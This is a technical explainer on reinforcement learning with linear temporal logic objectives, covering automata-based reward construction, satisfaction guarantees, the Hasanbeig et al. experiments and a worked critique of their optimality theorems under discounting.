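# Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives: Satisfaction Guarantees and Transfer Between Tasks

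## What does it mean to give a learning agent a temporal logic objective?

Reinforcement learning with temporal logic objectives combines machine learning with formal verification. A designer writes a task as a logical formula about which events must happen, in what order and how often, and an agent learns by trial and error to act so that the formula holds. In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot with a one-line formula that required it to photograph one target repeatedly, carry the pictures to a user, visit another target at least once and never hit an obstacle.

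In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a numerical reward to each step instead of writing a formula, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, 2020) describes the usual way of choosing rewards as heuristics and tedious parameter tuning, after which the agent may still learn behaviour that people find unpredictable. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) adds two practical reasons for preferring a formula. Anyone can check a trained policy against it independently, and the learning algorithm has the formula from the start, whereas it must discover rewards by exploring.

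### Markov decision processes, rewards and Q-learning

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a starting state s₀, and a function P that gives the probability P(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In a grid world, the states are cells and the actions are moves, and on a slippery floor the same move can land the agent in any of several neighbouring cells. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

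A policy is a rule for picking actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, while a general policy may use the whole history. Both kinds may randomise.

In reinforcement learning, the agent knows the states S and actions A but not the transition probabilities P. Alur and colleagues model the agent's access to the world as a simulator with two commands. One returns the agent to the initial state s₀, and the other takes an action and draws the next state according to P. With a real robot, the robot itself serves as the simulator.

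Each step n also yields a reward rₙ. The usual aim is to maximise the expected discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. It also makes early rewards worth more than late ones, which turns out to matter a good deal for logical tasks.

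Q-learning is the best-known algorithm for this problem when states and actions are few enough to list. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a), its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it observes the reward r and the next state s′, and changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. Suppose every entry starts at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent steps into a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The entry for that last step rises to 0.5. The next time the agent reaches the cell before the goal, the entry for the step that led there rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225,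 although that step gave no reward. Repeated updates spread the goal's value to earlier steps in this way.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning it never estimates P. The table converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate meets mild conditions. Hasanbeig and colleagues ensure this exploration with a common method in which the agent takes a random action with probability 1/k in episode k, and otherwise takes the action with the highest table entry.

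### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about infinite sequences. It dates back to Amir Pnueli's 1977 work on specifying program behaviour. Its formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are either true or false at a given moment. For example, "user" might mean that the robot is where the user is, and "obs" that it is touching an obstacle. A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true there. A run s₀ s₁ s₂ … of the MDP thus yields an infinite sequence of label sets, and a formula is true or false of that sequence.

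The grammar is short:

φ ::= true | p | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ¬φ | ○φ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here p is an atomic proposition, ∧ is "and" and ¬ is "not". The formula ○φ ("next") holds at a position if φ holds at the next position. The formula φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") holds if φ₂ holds now or at some later position and φ₁ holds at every position before that. Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, stands for true U φ, and "always φ", written □φ, stands for ¬◇¬φ. Many papers write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □.

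Nesting the last two operators gives the formulas that set LTL apart from a plain list of goals. □◇p means that at every moment, p holds now or will hold later, so p holds infinitely often. ◇□p means that from some moment on, p always holds. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) restates three classic control problems in this notation. Balancing a pole on a cart is □up, driving an underpowered car out of a valley is ◇goal, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it there is ◇□up.

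The robot's task from Hasanbeig and colleagues uses nearly everything at once:

◇target1 ∧ □◇target2 ∧ □◇user ∧ (¬user U target2) ∧ □¬obs

The robot must reach target 1 at some point. It must also visit target 2 infinitely often to take pictures, and the user infinitely often to upload them. The until clause forbids visiting the user before the first visit to target 2, because the robot would have no picture to deliver. The last clause requires the robot to always avoid obstacles. The robot moves on a grid of 100 cells and has ten actions: it can move in one of four directions or stand still, each with or without taking a picture. The targets and the user also move, so Hasanbeig and colleagues treat each cell's labels as random, with probabilities the robot does not know.

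The clauses differ in whether a finite run can show that they are satisfied or violated. One collision permanently violates □¬obs, and one premature visit to the user violates the until clause. No finite run can establish whether □◇user holds, because the robot may stop delivering after a million deliveries or start after a million idle steps.

Logics related to LTL describe other kinds of task. Signal temporal logic compares real-valued signals, such as speed, with thresholds, and metric interval temporal logic attaches time windows to the temporal operators.

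### The probability of satisfying a formula

Because the environment is random, the same policy can produce one run that satisfies the formula and another that violates it. Each policy therefore has a satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula.

The definition builds up from finite beginnings. The probability that a run begins s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ … sₜ is a product with two factors for each step: the probability that the policy picks aᵢ given the history so far, and P(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁). These products determine a unique probability measure on infinite runs. The set of runs that satisfy a given LTL formula is always measurable, as Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, point out, so the following quantity exists for every policy π and formula φ:

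Pr(π ⊨ φ) = the probability, under π, of the runs s₀ s₁ s₂ … for which L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) … satisfies φ

Yang and colleagues treat satisfying an LTL formula as an objective like any other. A run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so the expected score is the probability of satisfaction. An LTL objective therefore resembles a single reward given only at the end of an infinite run, which no agent reaches.

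A three-state example is small enough to work out by hand. A robot begins at "start" and can rush or creep. Once it reaches "goal" or "obstacle", it stays there.

| Action at start | to goal | to obstacle | stays at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Creep | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

A robot that rushes satisfies the formula ◇goal ∧ □¬obs with probability 0.8. A robot that always creeps may arrive on the first step (with probability 0.09), on the second (0.9 × 0.09), on the third (0.9² × 0.09) and so on, which sums to 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Solving p = 0.09 + 0.9p for the satisfaction probability p gives the same answer. The robot could also creep forever without arriving, which would violate ◇goal, but the probability of this is the limit of 0.9ⁿ, which is 0. Creeping is therefore the best policy, and 0.9 is the maximum satisfaction probability.

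The maximum probability of satisfying a temporal logic objective can be low. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) use an eight-state MDP where the task is to visit one particular state infinitely often. From the starting state, the best possible policy succeeds with probability 0.224, so an algorithm can maximise the satisfaction probability and still produce a policy that fails more than three times out of four.

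The satisfaction probability can also be zero for a task that looks reasonable. In a second experiment, Hasanbeig and colleagues gave their robot a noisy controller that carried out the chosen action with probability 0.8 and a random other action the rest of the time. Each journey between target 2 and the user carried some chance of a collision, and the formula requires infinitely many journeys. If the chance were only 1% per round trip, the robot would survive 500 round trips with probability 0.7%, and infinitely many with probability 0. Every policy scores 0 in that environment, so the satisfaction probability alone can't be used to rank a robot that crashes after a year above one that crashes within a minute.

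The word "satisfies" has different meanings in this literature. For Ding and colleagues, a policy satisfies a formula almost surely when the formula holds with probability 1, while in Hasanbeig's thesis a policy satisfies a formula whenever that probability is above 0.

### Why the agent needs memory

Putting rewards on the states instead of using logic fails for tasks that must be done in order. Suppose a junction has room A on its left and room B on its right, and every action in either room leads back to the junction. The robot starts at the junction and must visit A first and B afterwards, which is written (¬B U A) ∧ ◇B. A robot with a single bit of memory can do this with probability 1 by going left until it has seen A and right from then on.

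For any rewards on the three places and any discount factor below 1, some deterministic memoryless policy earns the highest possible return, by a standard theorem on finite MDPs. Such a policy always makes the same choice at the junction. If it goes left, it never reaches B, and if it goes right, it reaches B before A, so it fails with probability 1 in both cases.

Choosing randomly at the junction helps only partly. A robot that goes left with probability p < 1 satisfies the formula with probability p, because its first move must be left and it is then certain to go right eventually. With p = 0.99, a robot that went left first would return to the junction about 100 times on average before turning right. No reward on the three places makes this random policy the only optimal one, because any reward that makes it optimal also makes both of the failing policies optimal.

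Adding the missing fact to the state solves this problem. If the state distinguishes "at the junction, A not yet seen" from "at the junction, A seen", a reward on the current state works again. For general formulas, the added component is the state of an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels and records progress. Fu and Topcu explain that a memoryless policy on pairs of environment state and automaton state is a finite-memory policy in the original environment. Alur and colleagues also discuss reward machines, which put the memory inside the reward function, so the same transition can earn different rewards depending on what came before.

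Hasanbeig and colleagues ran into this problem in a version of Pac-Man, where the agent had to eat two pieces of food in either order and avoid ghosts that chased it 90% of the time. Standard Q-learning with fixed rewards did not produce an optimal policy in their experiments. One game is weak evidence about how often fixed rewards fail in practice, but the junction example shows that for some tasks no choice of fixed rewards works.

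### Four senses of "guarantee"

Papers in this field regularly claim guarantees, but "guarantee" can mean four different things, and a method can provide one without the others.

*Optimality preservation* means that every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability. It concerns the reward alone, before any learning takes place. Alur and colleagues define it for translations that produce a reward specification from the states, actions, labels and formula. Since the learner does not know P, the property must hold for every possible P.

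The three-state example shows how easily it fails. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, and γ is 0.9. Rushing is worth 0.8, while creeping is worth v, where v = 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, which gives about 0.47. Maximising the discounted reward therefore leads the robot to rush, even though creeping is more likely to satisfy the formula. Creeping has the higher value only when γ exceeds roughly 0.986, and calculating that threshold requires the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

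An algorithm *converges in the limit* if, with probability 1, the values of the policies it produces, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, approach the best achievable value. Q-learning has this property for discounted reward. In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, it would converge to rushing, which is optimal for the discounted reward but not for the formula. Convergence is therefore sure to lead to the best value for a formula only if the reward preserves optimality. It also sets no limit on how long learning takes, so the policy may still be poor after a million steps.

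For a fixed tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a *PAC guarantee* (for "probably approximately correct") gives a number of samples N after which the algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best. Yang and colleagues use this version. Alur and colleagues instead require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of all the policies the algorithm ever outputs are worse than ε-optimal, wherever they fall in the sequence. In both versions N may depend on the number of states and actions, the formula, ε and δ, but not on P, because the user must be able to calculate N before knowing the environment.

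*Verification* checks one finished policy. Fixing the policy removes all choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, whose satisfaction probability a program can calculate. Hasanbeig and colleagues name dynamic programming and the probabilistic model checker PRISM as tools for this, and they report a probability of 1 for the robot with the exact controller and 0 for the one with the noisy controller. The calculation needs the transition probabilities, or a good model of them, even if the learning did not. It also gives no information about other policies, so it can't show whether a better one exists. The result for the rushing robot is 0.8, although 0.9 was available, and the result for Fu and Topcu's eight-state example is 0.224, which is low but optimal.

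### From known models to unknown ones

Work on MDPs with LTL tasks began with planning, where the probabilities are known in advance. By 2011 several groups could compute policies that maximise the probability of satisfying a task in a given model. Ding and colleagues then considered tasks that some policy satisfies with probability 1, and looked among such policies for one that minimises the average cost between repeated events, such as the fuel a robot burns between two data uploads. Their algorithm finds an optimal policy only under conditions they call heavy, and otherwise returns a suboptimal one.

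Two approaches to learning with unknown probabilities followed in 2014. In one, Fu and Topcu had the agent count transitions, build an estimated model and plan in it. They proved a PAC-type result in which the number of samples grows polynomially with the sizes of the MDP and the automaton, 1/ε, 1/δ and a finite time horizon T. They compare the learned policy's chance of succeeding within T steps with the best policy's chance of ever succeeding.

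Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, turned the formula into rewards instead, positive for automaton states that a run should visit infinitely often and negative for those it may visit only finitely often. They proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then maximising the reward finds such a policy, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. The theorem shows that suitable values exist but gives no way to compute them. For tasks that no policy can satisfy with probability 1, they reported only experiments, on a grid world and a traffic network.

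Both 2014 methods estimate transition probabilities as they learn. Model-free methods for full LTL began to appear in 2018. Hasanbeig dates his own to a preprint from January of that year and claims it was the first. In the 2019 version, Hasanbeig and colleagues state that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula, and that Q-learning converges to this policy in the limit. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) make the same two claims for a different scheme of rewards and discounts, listing them as separate results. Together, the two results would make it possible to learn the best policy for a formula without a model of the environment.

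## How does a formula become a reward the agent can learn from?

Hasanbeig and colleagues use a program to translate the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine whose state the agent tracks as it moves. The agent receives a fixed reward r whenever the machine reaches a state that counts as new progress. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening published the core of this method in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* in 2018, for environments with fixed labels. The 2019 version extends it to labels that change at random.

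### An environment with random labels

Hasanbeig and colleagues use what they call a probabilistically-labelled MDP, which replaces the fixed labelling function of an ordinary MDP with a probability Pₗ(x, ℓ) that the robot observes the label set ℓ when it is in cell x. For example, the robot might find the user in a cell on 30% of visits and nothing there the rest of the time.

The robot can always observe its current cell and the labels that hold there, but not which moves are impossible. Some earlier methods can't be used here because they needed a graph of the possible moves before learning began.

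The model draws new labels at every step, based only on the current cell. It therefore describes a user who may appear in any of several cells at any moment, not one who walks from a cell to its neighbour. The labels also don't depend on the action. The formula mentions only places, so a robot that visits target 2 forever satisfies it even with its camera off.

### From formula to automaton

A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences, one label set at each step. It has a set Q of states, a starting state q₀, a transition function δ, and one or more accepting sets F₁, F₂, …, each a subset of Q. A run is accepting if it visits every accepting set infinitely often, and the automaton accepts a sequence if at least one of its runs on that sequence is accepting. For □◇target2 ∧ □◇user, one accepting set can contain the states the automaton enters on reading target2,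 and the other the states it enters on reading user.

Some formulas need a non-deterministic Büchi automaton, which can move in more than one way on the same input. One example is ◇□t, which requires t to hold from some moment on. We can't tell after any finite number of steps whether t has begun to hold for good, and no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy this formula. A non-deterministic automaton accepts a sequence if any of its possible runs succeeds. But whether a run succeeds depends on the entire infinite sequence, while an agent has to choose its next action knowing only the past.

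A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) allows only a little branching. Its states are divided into an initial part and an accepting part, which contains all the accepting sets. From each state in the accepting part, every label set leads to exactly one next state, also in that part, so a run that enters it never leaves. ε-transitions connect the two parts and change the automaton's state without reading any input. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance ε of a PAC guarantee.) *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a definition in which ε-transitions can start only in the initial part, so no choices remain once a run has entered the accepting part. The translation that Hasanbeig and colleagues use also makes the initial part deterministic, apart from the ε-transitions.

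Hasanbeig's thesis gives a two-state LDBA for ◇□t. The automaton can stay in q₀ whatever it reads. An ε-transition leads from q₀ to the accepting state q₁, where the automaton can remain only while it reads t. The agent chooses when to take the ε-transition, and taking it late doesn't hurt the run's chances of being accepted. By taking it, the agent guesses that it can keep t true from then on. If t fails even once afterwards, the automaton rejects the run, even if t later becomes true for good.

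A formula can also require the agent to choose between guesses. For a ∧ ○(◇□a ∨ ◇□b), the thesis's automaton has two ε-transitions, one for "a from now on" and one for "b from now on". In the accompanying example, the agent ends up in a state labelled b that it cannot leave, so guessing b succeeds and guessing a fails. The agent learns which guess to make from the rewards that follow, just as it learns which direction to move.

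### Why not use a Rabin automaton?

Most earlier work on MDPs translated formulas into deterministic Rabin automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs (Gᵢ, Bᵢ) of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often. This condition can express ◇□t without guessing, using a single pair in which G contains the state the automaton enters on reading t and B contains the state it enters otherwise.

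The drawback of the Rabin automaton is its size. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that in the worst case its number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5, that is 2 to the power 32, or over four billion. An LDBA needs only exponentially many states for the fragment of LTL in which no "until" stands inside an "always". The robot's formula belongs to this fragment, because its only until is outside every □ and the fragment treats ◇ as a separate operator rather than as an until. For the rest of LTL, the LDBA is nearly as large as the Rabin automaton.

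Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, derived translations into both kinds of automaton from a single theorem about formulas, and proved that the resulting automata are asymptotically optimal in size. *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (2026) translates formulas that also contain operators about the past directly into an LDBA. Earlier methods had to build a non-deterministic Büchi automaton for these formulas first.

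For the robot's formula, Hasanbeig and colleagues report 5 states for the LDBA and 11 for the Rabin automaton. For their Pac-Man formula they report 4 and 5 respectively, but this difference may only reflect how they counted the states. A deterministic automaton for that formula needs a separate state for each of five situations: nothing eaten, only the first food eaten, only the second eaten, both eaten, and caught by a ghost. Hasanbeig's thesis draws the LDBA with all five, so the 4 presumably leaves out the state for being caught.

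Hasanbeig and colleagues (2018) compared their method with the Rabin-based method of Sadigh and colleagues on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agent had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and avoid region C. The LDBA had 3 states and the Rabin automaton 6, so the combined system had 75 states instead of 150. Learning took 50 iterations instead of 600, but halving the number of states alone is unlikely to explain the twelvefold difference. The algorithms also differ in that Sadigh and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities as they learn, while the 2018 method learns its policy without them.

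A Büchi condition is also easier to turn into a reward than a Rabin condition. It only requires the agent to visit certain states infinitely often, so positive rewards are enough. A Rabin pair also includes states that the agent must eventually stop visiting. Sadigh and colleagues penalize visits to these states, and each pair needs its own reward function.

### Running the environment and the automaton together

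A state of the product MDP is a triple (x, ℓ, q) of the robot's cell, the labels it observes there and the automaton's state. When the robot takes action a, the environment determines the new cell and labels, and the automaton's next state follows from the labels:

P((x, ℓ, q), a, (x′, ℓ′, q′)) = P(x, a, x′) · Pₗ(x′, ℓ′), where q′ = δ(q, ℓ′)

Each ε-transition becomes an extra action, so the guess it represents gets its own entry in the Q-table. If the agent takes this action, the automaton changes state with probability 1 while the robot's cell and labels stay the same.

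The robot's task has 100 cells and four propositions, which can form 16 label sets. With the 5-state LDBA, the product has at most 100 × 16 × 5 = 8,000 states. With the 11-state Rabin automaton, it would have up to 17,600. A Q-learner has to try each action many times in each reachable state, so the automaton's size affects how long it must explore.

The agent builds this product as it explores rather than in advance, which Hasanbeig and colleagues describe as building it "on-the-fly". It stores the automaton, which is small, and keeps track of the automaton's current state. After each move, it reads the labels and looks up the next automaton state, which is unique unless the agent has chosen an ε-transition. The Q-table needs entries only for the states the agent reaches, and the agent never needs transition probabilities.

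### The accepting frontier

Rewarding every visit to an accepting set would not be enough. If target 2 and the user each had an accepting set, a robot could stay at target 2 and collect a reward each time it observed the target, without ever delivering a picture.

Hasanbeig and colleagues prevent this with the *accepting frontier*, a list A of the accepting sets that the agent still has to visit in the current round. A starts with every accepting set. When the automaton enters a state that belongs to a set in A, the agent receives a reward r, which can be any positive number, and that set is removed from A. When the last set is removed, A is reset to all the accepting sets except the one just visited. Every other transition earns 0.

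With two accepting sets, the rewards run as follows.

| Automaton enters | Frontier before | Reward | Frontier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | F₁, F₂ | r | F₂ |
| F₁ again | F₂ | 0 | F₂ |
| F₂ | F₂ | r | F₁ |
| F₂ again | F₁ | 0 | F₁ |
| F₁ | F₁ | r | F₂ |

An agent keeps earning r by alternating between the two sets, but soon stops earning it if it stays at one. A run therefore collects infinitely many rewards if and only if it visits both sets infinitely often.

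The 2019 definition fails when the automaton has only one accepting set, as it does for ◇□t. The first visit removes that set from the list, and the list is then refilled with every set except the one just visited, which leaves it empty forever. With the two-state automaton for ◇□t, the agent would be rewarded only once, for taking the ε-transition, whether or not t held afterwards. Hasanbeig's thesis corrects this by adding a case that keeps the set on the list when it is the only one, so the agent earns a reward at every step the automaton remains in q₁.

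The product state does not include the frontier, so the Q-table has one entry for each combination of cell, label set, automaton state and action, regardless of what the agent still has to visit. Hasanbeig and colleagues state as a proposition that the automaton's state alone determines the frontier. Their theorem that the highest-reward policy is also the most likely to satisfy the formula depends on this proposition.

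### Q-learning in episodes

Learning proceeds in episodes, each of which starts from the same initial state. In each step, the agent

1. picks an action, which may be an ε-transition;
2. observes the new cell and its labels;
3. looks up the next automaton state;
4. receives r or 0 according to the frontier, and updates the frontier if it received r;
5. updates one entry of the Q-table.

The learning rate is 1/C(s, a), where C(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in product state s. The first experience of a state-action pair therefore replaces the pair's entry, the second has a weight of 1/2, and the hundredth has a weight of 1/100.

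An episode ends after τ steps or when the automaton enters a *non-accepting sink component*, a group of states from which the run can no longer be accepted. For the robot, this happens when it hits an obstacle. The robot receives no penalty for the collision, but it loses the rewards it could still have earned in that episode. The agent needs to restart because many environments contain traps, and a single endless run could get stuck in one before the agent had learned anything about the rest of the environment.

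Anyone who implements the algorithm has to fill in two details. The formal definition of a sink component is a largest possible group of mutually reachable states that misses at least one accepting set. The state q₀ in the automaton for ◇□t fits this definition, so applying it literally would end every episode at the start. The thesis explains in words that a sink must also be impossible to escape. The printed algorithm also sets the step counter to zero only once, before the first episode, although the text treats τ as a limit for each episode.

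The final policy picks the action with the highest Q-value for the current cell, labels and automaton state. Any other model-free algorithm could replace Q-learning, and Hasanbeig later used neural networks for continuous environments.

### Where the agent can succeed forever

When the transition probabilities are known, a planner can find the best policy with a different method, which can also be used to determine when the satisfaction probability is zero.

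An *end component* is a set of product states, with some of the actions available in each, such that an agent using only those actions never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. An end component is accepting if it contains at least one state from every accepting set, and maximal if no larger end component contains it. An *accepting maximal end component* (AMEC) is therefore a part of the product MDP where the agent can stay forever and keep meeting the acceptance condition. If the agent keeps trying all the permitted actions, it visits every state in the component infinitely often with probability 1.

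Conversely, under any policy, the set of states that a run visits infinitely often forms an end component with probability 1. The maximum probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the maximum probability of reaching an AMEC. In the earlier example of a robot that can rush or creep to a goal, the goal by itself is an AMEC. A creeping robot reaches it with probability 0.9, which is the maximum satisfaction probability.

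A planner needs at least the graph of possible moves to find the AMECs, and Hasanbeig and colleagues say the search time grows with the square of the product's size. Their algorithm skips this search. They expect the rewards to lead the agent to an AMEC, because once there it can keep collecting them forever.

### Three experiments

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the 2019 method on three tasks, using MATLAB on a computer with 4 GB of memory. Two of the tasks used the 10 × 10 grid and the formula about targets, the user and obstacles.

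| Task | Episodes | Time | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, exact motion | 260,000 | about 30 minutes | 1 |
| Grid, chosen action carried out 80% of the time | 800,000 | about 2 hours | 0 |
| Pac-Man | 186,000 | not reported | not reported |

When the robot's motion is exact, an AMEC exists. The targets and the user still appear at random, but the robot can take a route through cells that never contain an obstacle and wait in the right places until they appear. The learned policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. This is the strongest of the three results because the probability comes from analyzing the finished policy and does not depend on the optimality theorem.

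In the Pac-Man task, the agent's moves were deterministic and the uncertainty came from the ghosts. Hasanbeig and colleagues plot the expected return, which rises over 186,000 episodes. They give neither the reward r nor the discount factor γ for this curve, so a reader can't convert it into a probability of winning.

In the 2018 paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues report that the Pac-Man agent found a stable winning policy after almost 20,000 episodes and needed about 25 steps on average to win. They put human-level play at 23 steps when the ghosts move deterministically. Standard Q-learning, rewarded for winning, succeeded only occasionally and after very many steps.

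The same paper contains a larger test of satisfaction probabilities below 1. A robot moved on a 40 × 40 grid, where the chosen action worked 85% of the time and a random move replaced it otherwise. Its task was

◇(p ∧ ◇t) ∧ □(t → □t) ∧ □(u → □u)

The robot had to pass through the area p, then reach the target t and stay there. The formula's last clause requires a robot that enters the unsafe area u to remain there, which keeps it out of u indirectly because it could then never reach t. The robot learned its policy in 400,000 steps over 200 episodes. Alongside the Q-table, a second procedure counted how often each action led to each next state and used these frequencies to calculate the maximum probability of satisfying the formula. The results matched those of the model checker PRISM on one of the two large grids and on a small 3 × 3 grid. The policy is model-free, but the calculation of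 the satisfaction probability that certifies it is not, because it relies on estimated transition probabilities.

### What does "closest to satisfaction" mean?

The noisy grid has no AMEC because, as Hasanbeig and colleagues explain, every trip between target 2 and the user risks a collision.

The noise is worse than this explanation suggests. When the controller fails, it picks one of the other actions at random, so at every step the robot may move in any direction, whatever the policy. On a 10 × 10 grid, at most 18 moves separate any cell from an obstacle. The probability of a collision within any 18 steps is therefore at least some fixed positive number, and over an infinite run the robot collides with probability 1. The clause □¬obs by itself has satisfaction probability 0, even for a robot that ignores the targets and the user and tries only to avoid obstacles.

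Hasanbeig and colleagues note that PRISM could not produce a useful policy here, even if it were given all the transition probabilities, because every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the formula. Their algorithm still produces one because the robot earns rewards until it crashes. They claim that this policy is the "closest" to satisfying the formula, and they define one failing policy as closer than another if its runs have more intersections with the accepting sets.

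Suppose target 2 and the user each have an accepting set, and the robot can take either of two routes between them. It crashes on 1% of trips on the long route and 5% on the short one. On average, it completes 99 trips before a crash if it always takes the long route, and 19 if it always takes the short one. Each completed trip earns r, so the long route has the higher return without discounting. Undiscounted return is a sensible way to rank policies that all fail eventually.

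Hasanbeig's thesis changes the definition to count *distinct* accepting sets. This suits tasks where the agent can reach some of the required places but not others. It is less useful on the noisy grid, where a robot that delivers one picture and then crashes has visited as many distinct sets as one that delivers a thousand.

Discounting causes a further problem. The proof of the 2019 claim assumes that the policy with the highest return also makes the most visits to accepting sets, which is true only if every visit counts equally (γ = 1). Hasanbeig and colleagues allow γ = 1 because their episodes are finite. Suppose instead that γ is 0.9 and a trip takes 40 steps on the long route and 10 on the short one. The long route is then worth about 0.015r and the short one about 0.50r. Q-learning would choose the short route, even though the robot completes about a fifth as many trips on it before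 crashing.

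## Does the policy with the most reward also satisfy the formula most often?

In the example of the two delivery routes, every policy ended in a crash, so discounting could only misrank policies that all failed. Discounting can also lead the agent to a worse policy when the task is achievable. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim otherwise in two theorems about μ*, the deterministic memoryless policy on the product MDP with the highest expected discounted return.

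According to their Theorem 4.2, if at least one deterministic memoryless policy on the product satisfies the formula with positive probability, then μ* does too. According to the much stronger Theorem 4.3, if the environment allows the formula to be satisfied, μ* has the highest satisfaction probability of any policy. Neither theorem puts a condition on the discount factor, and the definition of the return allows every γ from 0 to 1.

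### How the proofs work

Hasanbeig and colleagues prove Theorem 4.2 by counting rewards. A policy that can satisfy the formula has some chance of entering a part of the product where it meets every accepting set again and again and so collects rewards forever. If a policy cannot satisfy the formula, it eventually runs out of new sets to visit and stops collecting rewards. They conclude that for some γ the first policy earns more than the second.

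This argument works when γ is close enough to 1, but the theorem doesn't state that condition. With γ = 0.5, a single reward of r on the first step followed by certain failure gives a discounted return of r, while the same reward on every step from the sixth onwards gives only 0.0625r.

For Theorem 4.3, Hasanbeig and colleagues compare their agent with a planner that knows the transition probabilities. The planner receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 on reaching an accepting maximal end component (AMEC), so its expected return equals the probability of satisfying the formula. They assert that the agent's discounted return is a positive constant c times the planner's. If that were true, maximising one would maximise the other.

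They support this step with a known equivalence between two ways of discounting. For the same policy and rewards, multiplying the reward at step n by γⁿ gives the same expected total as leaving rewards at full size but ending the run with probability 1 − γ at each step. However, this equivalence doesn't relate a stream of rewards to a single reward for reaching an AMEC.

The proof holds only if c is the same for every policy. In the earlier example, a robot can rush or creep to a goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9. Rushing has a return of 0.8 and a satisfaction probability of 0.8, so c is 1. Creeping has a return of about 0.474 and a satisfaction probability of 0.9, so c is about 0.53. The value of c therefore depends on how long the agent takes to arrive and, if it keeps collecting rewards afterward, on how often it collects them.

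### A counterexample with two actions

Hahn, Perez and colleagues raised this objection a year earlier in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They point out that a policy certain to make progress every ten steps is better than one with a 50% chance of making progress at every step and a 50% chance of making none. Rewarding each accepting visit can favour the second policy.

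In an appendix, Hasanbeig and colleagues respond to the objection with an example they credit to Hahn and colleagues. The formula is □◇p, and the agent makes a single choice at the start. "Left" leads into a loop of three states, and p holds in one of them. "Right" leads with probability 1 − ν to a state where p holds forever, and with probability ν to a place where p never holds. If ν is 0.1, left satisfies the formula with probability 1 and right with probability 0.9.

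With γ = 0.99 and r = 1, the returns are

left: γ² + γ⁵ + γ⁸ + … = 0.9801 / (1 − 0.970299) ≈ 33

right: 0.9 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.9 / 0.01 = 90

The learner picks right, which is the worse action for the formula. The value of c is 33 for left and 100 for right.

A larger discount factor doesn't solve the problem. Hasanbeig and colleagues calculate that left has the higher return only if γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) is greater than 1 − ν. For γ below 1, this fraction is always less than one third. Left, the correct action, therefore has the higher return only when right succeeds less than a third of the time.

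### The reply: set γ to 1

Hasanbeig and colleagues accept that for some values of ν no γ below 1 works. They reply that their algorithm runs in episodes, which Hahn and colleagues overlooked, and that episodes allow γ to equal 1. Both infinite sums diverge at γ = 1, so they compare the sums of n rewards for each action. They find that as γ approaches 1, the ratio of the left sum to the right sum approaches 1/(1 − ν). For ν = 0.1 this is 1.11, which favours left.

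This comparison gives both actions the same number of rewards, but left needs 3n steps to earn as many as right can earn in n. The algorithm ends an episode after τ steps, regardless of how many rewards the agent has collected. With γ = 1 and r = 1, left earns about τ/3 per episode and right earns 0.9τ on average. For τ = 300, left earns about 100 and right averages 270, so the agent still prefers right. Neither paper includes this calculation, but it uses only the step limit in the published algorithm.

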